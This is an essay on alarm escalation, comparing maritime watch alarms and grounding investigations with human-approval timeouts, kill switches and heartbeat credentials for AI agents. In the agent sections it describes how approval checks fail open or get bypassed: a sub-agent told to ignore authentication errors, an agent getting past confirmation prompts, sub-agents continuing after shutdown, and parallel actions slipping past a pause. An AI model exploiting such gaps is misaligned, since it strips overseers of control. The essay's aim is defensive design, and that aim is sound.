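The International Maritime Organization's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) specifies how the alarm escalates. After each reset, the alarm stays quiet for 3 to 12 minutes, an interval chosen by the master (the ship's captain). If no one resets it in that time, a light flashes on the bridge, and then three alarms follow in turn, each reaching more people.

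Suppose the master has chosen 12 minutes and the officer falls asleep just after a reset. The ship is travelling at 12 knots, which is about 370 metres a minute.

| Time since the last reset | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 12 min | A light flashes on the bridge | 2.4 nautical miles (4.4 km) |
| 12 min 15 s | An alarm sounds on the bridge | 2.45 nautical miles (4.5 km) |
| 12 min 30 s | An alarm sounds where the master or a backup officer is | 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km) |
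| 14 min | An alarm sounds for other crew who could act | 2.8 nautical miles (5.2 km) |

Most of the delay is the quiet period. With a three-minute quiet period, the whole sequence would take five minutes and the ship would cover one nautical mile. But an officer who waited for the light each time would have to reset the alarm about 20 times an hour instead of five.

The last gap can be as long as three minutes on a large ship, to give the master time to reach the bridge. Cargo ships may also sound the alarm in everyone's quarters at once.

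The reset rules avoid some of the railways' mistakes. Holding a button down does not restart the timer, so a weight left on it won't stop the alarm. The reset buttons work only from places on the bridge with a proper view out, so to silence the alarm, a master in his bunk has to go to the bridge, where he can see what is wrong.

The officer on the bridge can cancel every alarm with a single press, including the one in the master's cabin. If the officer wakes after the cabin alarm has started and presses the button, the master will hear the noise stop and may well go back to sleep.

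### Danio, 2013

At 3:30 a.m. on March 16, 2013, the cargo ship Danio ran onto the Farne Islands, off north-east England, at 8 knots. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch concluded in its *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Danio* (2014) that the chief officer had fallen asleep alone on the bridge. He said he had sat on the bridge sofa to put in eye drops and leaned his head back to keep them in. He and the master were the only navigating officers and took alternate six-hour watches. The chief officer also supervised the cargo in port and had worked 17 hours on March 14. Nobody was hurt, but the ship spent 12 days on the rocks.

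Danio had a working watch alarm, installed the previous July, that met the international standard. Ships of this size did not yet have to carry one. The crew kept it permanently off. The master and chief officer were new to the company and unfamiliar with the unit, and neither could recall anyone using it. The owners knew the alarm's benefits but had no written policy on using it, although a risk assessment on board listed it as a precaution against grounding. An internal audit three weeks before the accident had found no deficiencies.

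The alarm would have had plenty of time to work. The MAIB thought the chief officer had probably fallen asleep within an hour of starting his watch at 11 p.m. Even with the longest interval, the alarm would have sounded in the master's cabin by about a quarter past midnight. At 8 knots, the ship would still have had about 26 nautical miles to go.

The control panel had a lock, but the crew left the key in it. The investigators pointed out that in automatic mode the alarm would have come on with the autopilot, and that removing the key would have made the alarm very difficult to bypass. They made no formal recommendation about the key, but they asked the owner to have its auditors check what crews actually did, including whether they used watch alarms. They also asked Britain's maritime regulator to press for at least two watchkeepers besides the master on ships making short sea voyages, which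 would have put another person aboard Danio for the alarm to wake.

### Lysblink Seaways, 2015

On the night of February 17, 2015, the chief officer of the cargo ship Lysblink Seaways drank about half a litre of rum after an upsetting phone call. He took over the watch at midnight and was alone on the bridge because he had told the seaman on duty to stay in the deck office. At 2:32 a.m. the ship hit the west coast of Scotland at 13.3 knots. It was beyond economic repair and was scrapped.

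The owner's rules required the watch alarm to be on whenever the ship was at sea. MAIB's *Grounding of Lysblink Seaways* (2015) found that the crew normally left it off and used a simpler alarm on the radar, because they could reset that one from the chair. The radar alarm, which the investigators compared to the "snooze" button on a bedside alarm clock, sounded quietly every six minutes, and only on the bridge.

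The officer kept resetting the alarm almost until the ship struck. At 2:12 he reset it but missed a turn. If the alarm kept to its six-minute interval, he reset it three more times while the ship passed a buoy on the wrong side and narrowly missed some rocks. He put the helm hard over less than a minute before impact.

The MAIB thought that the proper alarm would probably have made him notice the missed turn sooner, because he would have had to leave his chair to reset it. That is plausible, but he might also have got up, pressed the button and sat down again without noticing the missed turn. The master's alarm sounds only if the officer fails to respond, so it won't alert the master to a drunk officer who answers every prompt.

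If the officer had passed out after last resetting the alarm at 2:12, a 12-minute interval would have meant the alarm sounded in the master's cabin at about 2:24. The master reached the bridge about two minutes after the actual grounding. At that pace, he would have had about five minutes to save the ship, although it would already have passed the first rocks. With a three-minute interval, he could have been on the bridge before the ship reached them.

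The investigators made no recommendations because the owner had already acted, removing the stocks of alcohol from similar ships and issuing instructions on posting lookouts. None of the measures listed in their report specifically concerned the watch alarm.

### Who holds the key

The international standard already restricts the watch alarm's controls to the master, but this achieves little if he leaves the key on the bridge, as the master of the cargo ship BBC Marmara did. In July 2021, the ship ran onto an island in western Scotland after its second officer, who had been drinking, fell asleep on watch. According to MAIB's *Grounding of the general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023), the voyage recorder picked up loud snoring 44 minutes before the impact. The officers found resetting the alarm a nuisance and usually left it disabled. The owner now requires masters to take the key off the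 bridge or protect the password.

This rule works only if the master wants the alarm on. In March 2025, the cargo ship Solong struck an anchored tanker in the North Sea. DW reported that one of Solong's crew was lost and presumed dead, and that a court convicted its captain of manslaughter. The Crown Prosecution Service said he had disabled the alarm while alone on watch. In *Motin Feb 2026 Sentencing Remarks* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026), the judge said he routinely sailed without it, knowing that this broke international rules. A lock to which only the captain had the key could not have prevented this. *All Hands On Tech* (2026), in Seaways, a magazine for ships' officers, asks whether crews routinely switch the alarm off when the master takes a watch, which suggests that the problem is familiar.

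The MAIB suggested removing the reason for switching the alarm off. The standard lets other bridge equipment reset the alarm, so an officer using the radar or chart display doesn't have to press a separate button. Infrared sensors can also reset it when they detect movement. BBC Marmara's owner is fitting these connections across its fleet.

An infrared sensor has the same drawback as the American alerter. The standard requires such equipment to register "physical activity and mental alertness", but the sensor detects only movement. An officer as drunk as the one on Lysblink Seaways could probably reset the alarm by shifting in his chair. Even so, this seems better than an alarm that is switched off, because it would eventually sound if the officer lay still.

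Owners also need a way to find out whether crews are using the watch alarm. BBC Marmara's voyage recorder did not record whether the alarm was on, and auditors rarely visited while the ship was at sea, so they had to rely on what the crew told them. The tram company in Croydon had better information, since its control room found out if someone disabled a camera.

Switching the alarm off is not rare. MAIB's *Grounding of feeder container vessel Coastal Isle* (2013) describes a ship with two independent watch alarms, neither in use. Norwegian inspectors found the alarm off on NCL Salten, a container ship that ran aground in May 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). In 20 of 81 investigations, the MAIB found an officer alone on watch at night or in poor visibility, a disabled alarm, or both. The count can't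 measure how often crews switch alarms off, because it combines two problems and includes only accidents. It also can't measure how often a working alarm woke a master in time.

### What other people add, and where the chain fails

Unlike a brake, a master who reaches the bridge can turn towards open water, slow down, or see that the officer was merely busy and go back to bed. He also has a much clearer signal than the guard at Waterfall or the conductor at Hinton, who each had to decide for himself whether something was wrong. When the alarm reaches the master, he knows that the officer has not responded to either a light or a noise.

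Other people can help only if someone awake can hear their calls. In October 2024, the chief officer of the cargo ship Kairit fell asleep off the Danish coast with the watch alarm off. *MV Kairit* (2025), a report by Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit, describes how Swedish and Danish authorities tried to reach the ship by radio and digital alert, and the company tried by telephone. Nobody answered for more than half an hour. The master then came up to take over the watch, found the phone ringing and the radio alarms sounding, and turned the ship away from the shore.

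The radio calls and alerts were sounding on the bridge, where the only person was asleep. More callers could not make up for the lack of an alarm in the master's cabin. The Swedish controllers had some warning, because the officer had sounded tired when answering an earlier call. A spoken reply can reveal fatigue that pressing a reset button would not, but the controllers still had no way to wake the master.

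The master of Emma Janneke fell asleep on watch in the Dover Strait in 2022. The watch alarm was off, and the MAIB found that even if it had been on, its last stage would have been highly unlikely to wake anyone. If the preceding stage sounded only in the master's cabin, it would have sounded in an empty room. Whenever the master takes a watch, that stage needs to call someone else.

The person who wakes must also know what to do. Under the standard, the final alarm should reach crew members "capable of taking corrective actions", but Danio's crew consisted of two navigating officers, an engineer, a cook and two seamen. With the chief officer asleep, only the master could be expected to take over the navigation. The others could have woken the chief officer, which would have been enough that night but not if he had collapsed. In a small crew, each false alarm also wakes the only other officer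 during the few hours he has to sleep before his own watch, which gives him a reason to want the alarm off.

Even a competent person who is awake may not act. A coastguard officer saw an alert when BBC Marmara strayed from the recommended route, 55 minutes before it grounded. The officer acknowledged the alert but did not call the ship, which seemed to be heading back towards the route. The ship then missed a scheduled radio report, and the officer, who was helping a colleague with a rescue elsewhere, did not follow it up. In 2018, another cargo ship, Priscilla, was heading for rocks off northern Scotland. The ship's officer answered two spoken warnings from shore but did too little to avoid the rocks.

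The international standard has no further stage if nobody comes to the bridge. The ship continues on autopilot at the same course and speed, which may be harmless for hours in open water but not near a coast. Automatically stopping the engine or turning the ship could be worse, depending on the wind, traffic and water depth, none of which a simple timer measures.

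## What agent software does today when nobody answers

When nobody answers, software for AI agents usually pauses the agent, whereas a ship keeps sailing after an unanswered watch alarm. The pause lasts five minutes in one company's example and up to a year in another company's product. The developer who builds the agent decides most of this, starting from the software company's defaults and example code.

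### Why requests go unanswered

People give agents long jobs and then do something else. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. An agent may work faster than a person, but hardly anyone will sit and watch a job of that size.

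A long job also produces many requests. Coding agents often work in a sandbox, a restricted area where they can edit files and run commands freely, and they ask before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 720, or about one in 14, went outside the sandbox, and each would have interrupted a user who approved actions by hand. If the agent acted every ten seconds, the 10,000 actions would take more than a day, with a request about every two minutes.

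Requests also go unanswered for ordinary reasons. Phillip's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* lists a message buried in an inbox, an approver who is away, and a system that restarts and loses track of the request. In the last case, the approver may have done nothing wrong.

### One request from start to finish

Temporal makes software that keeps long-running processes going when computers fail. Its *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, updated in October 2026, is a small example that follows a request from start to finish. A user asks the agent to delete all test data from the live production database. A language model analyses the request and proposes an action. If the proposal counts as risky, the run pauses and the program notifies a person. The example only prints a message in a terminal window, whereas a real system would send an email or a chat message.

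Phillip explains that during the pause, the process running the code hands its task back to a server and goes idle. The server keeps the run's history and timer in a database, so no program has to stay in memory. When an answer arrives or the timer runs out, a process replays the history to rebuild the state and continues from the line where the code stopped. This works the same way for a wait of five seconds or five months.

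The person approves or rejects the request by its identification number. The agent carries out the action if the person approves it, and cancels it if the person rejects it or doesn't answer within five minutes. If nobody answers in time, the run ends with a timeout result, and somebody has to start a new run to try again.

A five-minute limit is very short, given that waiting longer uses no computing power. A manager who went to make coffee could miss the request. But a long wait is also risky, because a deletion that made sense on Monday may no longer make sense when someone approves it on Friday. The right limit depends mostly on how quickly the facts behind the request can change.

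*How Code Mode works*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a different way to pause. The model writes a short program that uses outside services. When the program reaches an action that needs approval, the software records the action and aborts the program. After approval, the software runs the program again from the top, supplying saved results for the steps that already finished. The program has to make the same calls in the same order. If it checks the clock and takes a different path the second time, the run ends with an error, even though the person approved the action. Developers can prevent this by having the program save values such as the time on the first run.

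All of this happens only if the software first decides that an action needs a person. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends fixed rules for that decision in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. A model that has read the same untrusted material as the agent could be tricked into rating a dangerous action as safe.

Fixed rules also have gaps. The sample policy in Microsoft's *Chapter 5*, part of a tutorial for a toolkit that controls what agents may do, always allows document searches, always forbids deleting a database, and sends transfers of funds to a person. It also allows any action that no rule mentions, so an agent with a dangerous new tool would use it without asking anybody until someone wrote a rule.

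### How long each product waits

Temporal's example sets the five-minute limit, which is not a product default. Temporal's *Detecting Workflow failures* gives the default time limit on a whole run as infinite and generally advises against setting one. Developers who want something to happen after a certain time should put a timer in their own code, because without one the agent waits indefinitely.

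AWS Step Functions is similar. According to AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions*, the run sends out a token, a code that identifies the waiting step, and pauses until another program returns it. Developers can set a shorter time limit than the built-in one. In AWS's example, the step fails with a timeout error after ten minutes.

Workflows, Cloudflare's general product for long-running jobs, lets developers choose any wait from one second to 365 days, according to *Events and parameters*. Upstash, which sells tools to developers, also describes built-in limits, as does *wait for approval*, from a preview of documentation by Elastic, a search and security company. The table shows what each product does when the developer has not set a limit.

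| Product | Built-in wait | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | No limit | The run keeps waiting |
| AWS Step Functions | Up to one year | The run reaches its maximum length |
| Cloudflare Workflows | 24 hours | The run fails with an error |
| Cloudflare Code Mode | Until the application clears out old requests | The software marks the request as rejected |
| Elastic | 24 hours | The step fails |
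| Upstash | 7 days | The run resumes, with a marker that time ran out |

In Microsoft's tutorial, the toolkit denies a request if nobody answers within 300 seconds. Developers can set it to allow the request instead. Microsoft calls this rare, reasoning that an action safe enough to approve by default would not have needed human review.

None of the software in this group approves a request by default when nobody answers. The built-in waits vary greatly, but none depends on what the agent is asking to do. Unless a developer changes this, a request to email one customer expires after the same wait as a request to wipe a server.

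### How silence becomes approval by accident

A product that fails closed can still fail open because of the code a developer writes around it. In Cloudflare Workflows, an unanswered request normally ends the run with an error. To let the run continue, Cloudflare suggests catching the error, and its example code then logs "No approval received, proceeding with default action". The developer has to supply the default action. If the risky step comes after this block of code instead of inside it, the run reaches that step whether or not anybody approved.

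Cloudflare's guidance for agents has a subtler problem in how it handles timeouts. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, updated in July 2026, has an example that handles expense claims and waits seven days for approval. A separate snippet on timeouts checks for an empty result when a wait expires, but the waiting function runs on Workflows, where an expired wait raises an error instead. Cloudflare's *Run Workflows* also specifies an error when a person rejects a request.

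If an expired wait raises an error, the check never runs, nor does the next line, which reports an escalation to a manager. The problem is worse if the wait returns an empty result, because the main expense example has no check. It would record the approver as "undefined" and process a claim that nobody had approved. The error seems more likely, but a developer would be wise to test this by letting a request expire, as Temporal suggests doing with its example agent.

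Temporal's *Approval Pattern* notes that an expired wait raises an error in Python but only returns "false" in Java and TypeScript. An error is hard to overlook, but a developer can easily forget to check a returned value, and the code would then continue past the wait without an answer.

Elastic's approval step fails if nobody replies, but if a person declines, the step finishes successfully and the run continues. The developer therefore has to add a condition that checks the answer before the next action. Without that condition, the agent could isolate a computer from the network after an analyst had told it not to.

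### How replies get lost

Software also makes the opposite error, treating an answer as silence. Phillip's example code clears any stored decision just before it begins to wait, so it would erase a reply that arrived while the program was still writing its log entry. The run would then wait out its whole deadline. The same thing can happen when the program passes the request to a backup approver. Cloudflare Workflows avoids this by storing an early reply and delivering it when the run reaches the waiting step.

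AWS warns that an approver's answer can also be lost because of how the agent's code waits for it. Its AgentCore service regularly checks that an agent is still working. If waiting for a person blocks the rest of the code, the agent stops responding to those checks, and the service ends the session after 15 minutes. An answer given after 20 minutes could therefore arrive when the agent no longer exists.

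Phillip's code also takes the approver's identity from the message without checking it. Any program with access to the run could send an approval under a manager's email address, and the run would accept it, much as the alerter at Hoxie accepted an automatic horn.

### What the agent learns from a timeout

Several systems do not clearly distinguish a refusal from a timeout, though the two call for different behaviour. If a person has refused, the agent should drop the plan or find a safer one. If nobody has replied, it could reasonably do other work and ask again later.

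Microsoft's toolkit has a separate status for timeouts, but in the tutorial the final decision after five minutes without an answer is "deny", the same value that a person's refusal produces. Code Mode marks expired requests as rejected. In Phillip's example, the stored decision correctly shows a timeout, but the run's closing message reads "Document rejected by approver" even though no approver responded. Cloudflare's sample table for recording decisions accepts only "approved" and "rejected", so an auditor who read it later would find no trace of the requests that nobody answered.

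Temporal's approval pattern and AWS's Step Functions do better because each reports a timeout under a distinct name. The developer determines whether the model sees that name. In Temporal's example agent, the run has ended by the time the timeout is reported, so the model cannot respond.

Expiry also leaves earlier work in place. In Code Mode, a rejection ends the run but does not undo what the agent has already done. A developer can order a separate rollback, which works backwards through the completed actions and undoes only those for which someone has written instructions.

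For repeat requests, the products mainly guard against confusing an old request with a new one. Step Functions issues a new token after a timeout. Temporal's example ignores a decision whose number does not match the pending request. In Code Mode, a late approval cannot revive a run the software has already rejected. These precautions are sensible because someone clearing a week-old inbox might otherwise trigger an action that everyone had forgotten.

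A automatic denial after a timeout does not stop an agent from asking again. Microsoft's sample policy allows ten tool calls in total but does not separately limit requests for the same action. An agent denied after five minutes without an answer could file an identical request, and the approver might return to find several copies, each another chance for somebody to click "approve" just to clear the list.

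### Whether anyone else gets the request

The agent products leave it to the developer to involve a second person, although their makers provide plenty of advice and sample code.

In Temporal's approval pattern, an unanswered request triggers an email to a manager. If the manager doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the program rejects the request. Phillip's sample gives the approver 48 hours, with a reminder after 24, and then does the same for a backup. If neither answers, the program rejects the document after four days. Without a backup, it rejects the document after 48 hours.

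Cloudflare's sample code logs a reminder after four hours and an escalation to a manager after 24, but the developer has to add the code that contacts anyone. AWS advises developers to try a second reviewer, escalate to management, or fall back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. For agents built on its Bedrock Agents service, AWS leaves both the timeout and the choice of a second person to the application that displays the request.

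Microsoft's toolkit lets a developer require agreement from several reviewers, say two out of three, to protect against one careless approval. More people then have to answer before the agent can go on.

A ship's watch alarm reaches the master's cabin 15 seconds after it sounds on the bridge, while the agent examples take a day or two to reach the next person. That delay is probably fine for an expense claim, but a day is a long time for an agent that has stopped halfway through moving a company's customer records. A developer who copied the delay from these examples would have chosen it without thinking about the job.

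### What approval rates show about attention

AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". Trębacz and colleagues report that some users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences because they lack expertise, are tired, or both.

Other users approve commands in advance, so the agent runs them without sending a request that could go unanswered. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command that begins with the word "python". Since Python is a general programming language, that covers nearly anything a computer can do. At least one configuration permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex without the usual safeguards.

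Some products now have another model answer approval requests in the user's place. OpenAI tested its version on requests from March 2026 that its own staff had approved, and the model approved 99.1 percent of them. The model therefore rarely blocks what people accept, but the test does not measure how often people approve requests, because it included only requests they had approved.

Even from a person, a high approval rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. A reviewer who reads them all and refuses exactly those ten approves 99 percent. So does a reviewer who refuses ten at random without reading any, but this reviewer lets through 9.9 of the harmful requests on average. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent and someone who always clicked "yes" would approve 100 percent. It could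 take thousands of requests to notice that difference.

OpenAI's tests of its model reviewer show that a reviewer can approve most requests and still judge them well. The model refused 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, for instance by weakening security or permanently deleting something. It could do this while approving almost all real requests because harmful ones were rare in ordinary work. The approval rate alone could not have shown this, so OpenAI had to create harmful requests and count the refusals. A company could test its human approvers in the same way.

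The approval rate is more useful when a company breaks it down by type of action or time of day. Approving deletions as readily as harmless network calls, or approving everything after 4 p.m., is some evidence of inattention, though it is weak evidence if most of the deletions the agent proposes are sensible.

Response times can give further evidence of whether a person read a request before approving it. AWS recommends recording when each notification was sent, when the answer came back, and who gave it. A person who approves a page of database commands two seconds after opening it has not read them. A slow answer is harder to judge, because the person may have read carefully, or may have been away and then clicked as automatically as the drowsy drivers in Marburg released their pedals.

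AWS advises companies to store the agent's reasoning, its data and the likely consequences before they send the notification, and to show all this on the approval screen. For people who approve by email, it suggests a short-lived link to the same material. If the link expires before the request does, a reviewer who opens the email the next morning would have only the proposed action to go on. AWS says that reviewing an action without this context turns approval into a formality.

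## Which railway lessons apply to agents, and which do not

For example, an agent might move a company's customer database to a new server overnight. By 2 a.m. it has copied four million records and switched the website to the new database. The last step in its plan is to delete the old copy, which sits on a separate server that nothing else uses. But when the agent compares the two copies, 1,100 records don't match. It asks the database administrator whether to delete the old copy anyway, but she is asleep and nobody replies.

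The agent should keep the old copy until morning, because storing it costs only a few dollars and nobody can undo a deletion. That choice is easy, so the railway cases are more useful for the details, such as what should count as a reply and what state the agent should leave everything in.

### Proposals for dead man's switches on agents

Several recent proposals would make an agent's permission to act expire unless it is regularly renewed. *Kill switches and circuit breakers*, a blog post by the software vendor Zof AI, explicitly borrows the idea from the locomotive cab. In its design, the agent runs only while it receives a regular signal, or heartbeat, allowing it to continue.

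OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rules for how its models should behave, contains a simpler version. The scope of autonomy that a user and an assistant agree on must include a "shutdown timer", after which the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends similar time limits, so that agents shut down if the agent that started them disappears.

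The most detailed proposal comes from Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*. On a large job, one agent (the parent) often starts others (sub-agents). If an operator shuts down the parent, the sub-agents may carry on, because their login credentials can stay valid for an hour. Deochake's scheme works in three steps:

1. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs a short heartbeat message and sends it to its sub-agents.
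2. A sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat whenever it uses a service, such as a database.
3. The service checks the signature and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three 10-second periods old.

When the parent stops, its sub-agents therefore lose access within 40 seconds, plus any difference between the clocks, even if no stop message reaches them.

Deochake tested this with five sub-agents running on a language model. After the parent stopped, sub-agents with ordinary one-hour credentials made 175 more tool calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour. With heartbeats, on a shorter setting, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. In another test, a sub-agent received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors. It made 20 more calls when only the agent software's own safeguards could stop it. With heartbeats, it attempted ten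 calls and the service refused them all.

Railway timings would be far too slow for agents. Even 12 seconds was long enough for 48 calls. Parakhin (2026) calculates in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that a 60-second delay in withdrawing an agent's authority could allow about 6,000 unauthorised calls.

The heartbeat comes from a program, so it shows that the parent is running, not that a person is paying attention. A malfunctioning parent can keep sending heartbeats. Deochake acknowledges that the scheme doesn't detect misbehaviour and relies on someone else to notice it and shut the parent down. The scheme resembles a train's brake pipe more than a vigilance device, because it makes one stop take effect everywhere.

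Like the brake pipe, the heartbeat mechanism stops things when nothing dangerous has happened. Healthy sub-agents freeze after 40 seconds without heartbeats, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. When a simulation randomly dropped 10 percent of heartbeats, services wrongly refused only 0.15 percent of attempts. But real network faults often lose every message for minutes, which is much harder to tolerate than scattered losses.

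*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to the machines in a computing cluster. Each machine holds a short lease that it renews by sending heartbeats. It counts the lease from when it sent its last heartbeat and subtracts a safety margin, so it always stops before the coordinators treat the lease as expired.

Other designs have the agent send heartbeats so that people notice if it fails. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a server marks an agent unreachable after two and a half missed intervals and notifies whoever is monitoring the agent. Messages that other components send about the agent don't count as heartbeats, a distinction the alerter at Hoxie didn't make.

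*Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes a fruit fly laboratory that added a heartbeat after its camera stopped and researchers lost 51 hours of images before noticing. The heartbeat is a regular message confirming that the camera is working, and a missing message warns the researchers that something has failed. The warning doesn't depend on the laboratory's AI agent, which was logged out for eleven days of a later 26-day run.

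None of these signals would settle the question at 2 a.m., because the database agent is working properly and sending heartbeats on time but still needs a decision.

### What should count as a reply

An out-of-office reply from the administrator's email account should not count as approval of an agent's request, and neither should a security scanner opening the links in it. Death Plan Switch's *If you disappear, the right people are told* describes a tool that emails its owner every week to check that he is all right. The owner has to press a button rather than just open a link, because email scanners also open links.

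Another agent with access to the administrator's account could also press a button. *ADR 021 Live Man Switch AI Safety*, a design note from a small open-source project, found that an agent could get past passwords and confirmation prompts on a command that resets the system. The project's remedy is to require a sustained physical action, such as holding down a key, on the theory that this is harder for agents to automate. That may not stay true for long, since an agent that writes software can probably write a program to imitate a held key. Even if the action remains hard to automate, it shows only that somebody is there, as the dead man's switch did on the New York subway in 1904.

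*Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a much stricter test. Before a consequential action, the AI would have to make sure the person understood the reasons, costs and benefits, perhaps with a quiz. This resembles the "cognitive alerter" that American accident investigators wanted in 1999. A quiz seems reasonable before deleting the old copy of four million records, but it would be intolerable for every request.

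A simpler improvement is to ask a better question. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves people essentially guessing. The agent could instead show the administrator a sample of the 1,100 records and let her choose whether to delete the old copy, keep it until Friday, or investigate the differences first. She could still choose carelessly, but she would have to pick one of the three options instead of pressing "yes".

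*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions by the developer of a desktop program for running agents, describes a useful precaution for phones. A notification on a locked phone lets the owner refuse a request but not approve it. If the agent's message woke the administrator, a half-asleep tap could keep the old copy but couldn't delete it.

### Asking fewer questions, and asking them earlier

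Canadian crews put weights on their pedals partly because holding them down was uncomfortable, and people who use agents also find ways to avoid tiresome checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompts did not adequately explain what the command would do. Some reports involved both problems. These figures show that the problem exists, but not how often automatic approval causes harm.

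*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. Software that learns from past approvals to ask less often could therefore treat a user's fatigue as satisfaction.

Switching off prompts differs from weighting a pedal if the user still watches the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users auto-approved actions more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped answering prompts and started watching the work instead. That is sensible while they are awake, but it doesn't help once they are asleep. If the administrator had clicked "always allow" for database commands on Tuesday, the agent might have deleted the old copy at 2 a.m. without asking anybody.

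Joshi therefore recommends that the software check, for each stretch of work, whether a person is there to answer. If nobody is, it should immediately refuse anything that would need approval. The drawback is that people have to redesign overnight jobs to run without asking for approval.

The administrator could have made this decision at 5 p.m. Some products already let people approve a whole plan instead of each step. Her plan could have included a rule to delete the old copy if every record matched and otherwise keep it for a week. The agent would have had no reason to message her at 2 a.m. It would still need to ask about problems nobody had foreseen, but those requests would be rarer and easier to take seriously.

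### Whom to ask next

On a ship, an unanswered alarm goes to the master's cabin. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for coordinating groups of agents, similarly sends an unanswered question to the responsible agent's superior when the waiting time runs out. It includes the original objective and the evidence so far. The question stays open, and the software doesn't treat silence as acceptance. The superior is apparently another agent, so it could look for missing information but shouldn't be able to give a permission that only a person can give.

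For the database, the next person would be the engineer on call, who would need an account with the right permissions, enough training to understand the mismatched records, and clear authority to decide without the administrator. The guard at Waterfall had an emergency brake but no training in when to use it, and the conductor at Hinton was unsure whether the rules required him to brake. But the agent shouldn't wake the engineer for this question, because the old copy is safe until morning and an engineer who is repeatedly woken for harmless questions will eventually mute his phone.

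AutoSwarm also checks that the person or agent it asks doesn't need the paused work in order to respond. Companies should check their alerts the same way. If the on-call engineers' phone numbers are in the database that the agent is moving, the alert might never reach them.

### Keeping the old copy safe until morning

Even if the agent decides to wait, the old copy could be deleted overnight. Suppose the agent marked it for removal at 1:55, and a scheduled clean-up program runs at 3:00 and deletes everything marked. The copy would disappear while the agent waited for an answer, much as the train at Field rolled away while its crew waited to leave. The agent has to remove the mark and then check from time to time that the copy is still there.

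A pause for approval can also fail because the same agent keeps taking other actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five can pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause held back only one branch of the work, and another action from the same step went ahead while the person was still deciding. If the database agent had proposed deleting the old copy and its backups in one step, with approval required only for the copy, the administrator could refuse and still lose the backups.

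With real models running in unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It was less of a problem in more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made changes one at a time. Khan also found that in some frameworks, some actions finished after the software had reported a timeout, so even a logged timeout for a deletion wouldn't prove that the copy still existed.

Khan's remedy is a separate program that every outside action must pass through. It holds back the other actions during a pause and cancels an action if the person refuses it. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it cannot stop actions that bypass it.

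### Putting the check where the deletion happens

At Hinton, the better safety device was in the second locomotive, where it couldn't protect the train. An agent's approval check can also be in the wrong place. For example, the database agent may have a deletion tool that requires approval and a general command line that can erase the same files without approval.

The old server is a better place for the check. If the agent's account has no permission to delete anything there, the agent can't delete the copy through either route, and neither can a sub-agent using the same account. The administrator can grant the permission when she approves the deletion. Deochake also puts the check in the service that receives the request, which is why the malicious instruction didn't help the sub-agent get past it.

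### Where the comparison with trains fails

| | Train | Agent moving the database |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The driver | The agent |
| What a valid response contains | Any accepted movement | A decision about the old copy |
| What silence usually means | Something is wrong with the driver | The administrator is asleep |
| How to stop | Apply the brakes | Carry out several steps that depend on the task |

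A train has nobody driving it after its driver collapses, but an agent can work as well as before while the administrator is asleep. It lacks only one decision, so it doesn't need to stop everything. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that carry on with work that doesn't depend on a pending question and withdraw the question if they find the answer themselves. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends holding only the risky action and whatever depends on it. It argues that otherwise approvals would become a bottleneck and organisations would have a reason to reduce oversight.

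The database agent could use the time to investigate the 1,100 records. It might find that these customers had changed their addresses during the move. That would answer the factual question, but the agent still wouldn't have permission to delete anything unless the administrator had agreed beforehand to a rule allowing it.

It can be hard to tell which work is independent. Moving the company's sales reports to the new database seems unrelated to deleting the old one. But if the mismatched records turn out to mean that the new database is faulty, every system the agent has moved will make it harder to go back.

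A reply can also come too late, which is a bigger problem for a decision than for a sign of life. Suppose a colleague finds a serious fault at 6 a.m. and switches the website back to the old database. At 8 a.m. the administrator reads the agent's message and approves deleting the old database. If the agent acts on her reply, it will delete the database the website is using.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software saves the full request and resumes from the same point after approval. This keeps the request from changing, but the danger here is that the situation has changed. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a better method for this case, in which approval only triggers a check against the current state. That check would have to include whether anything was using the old copy.

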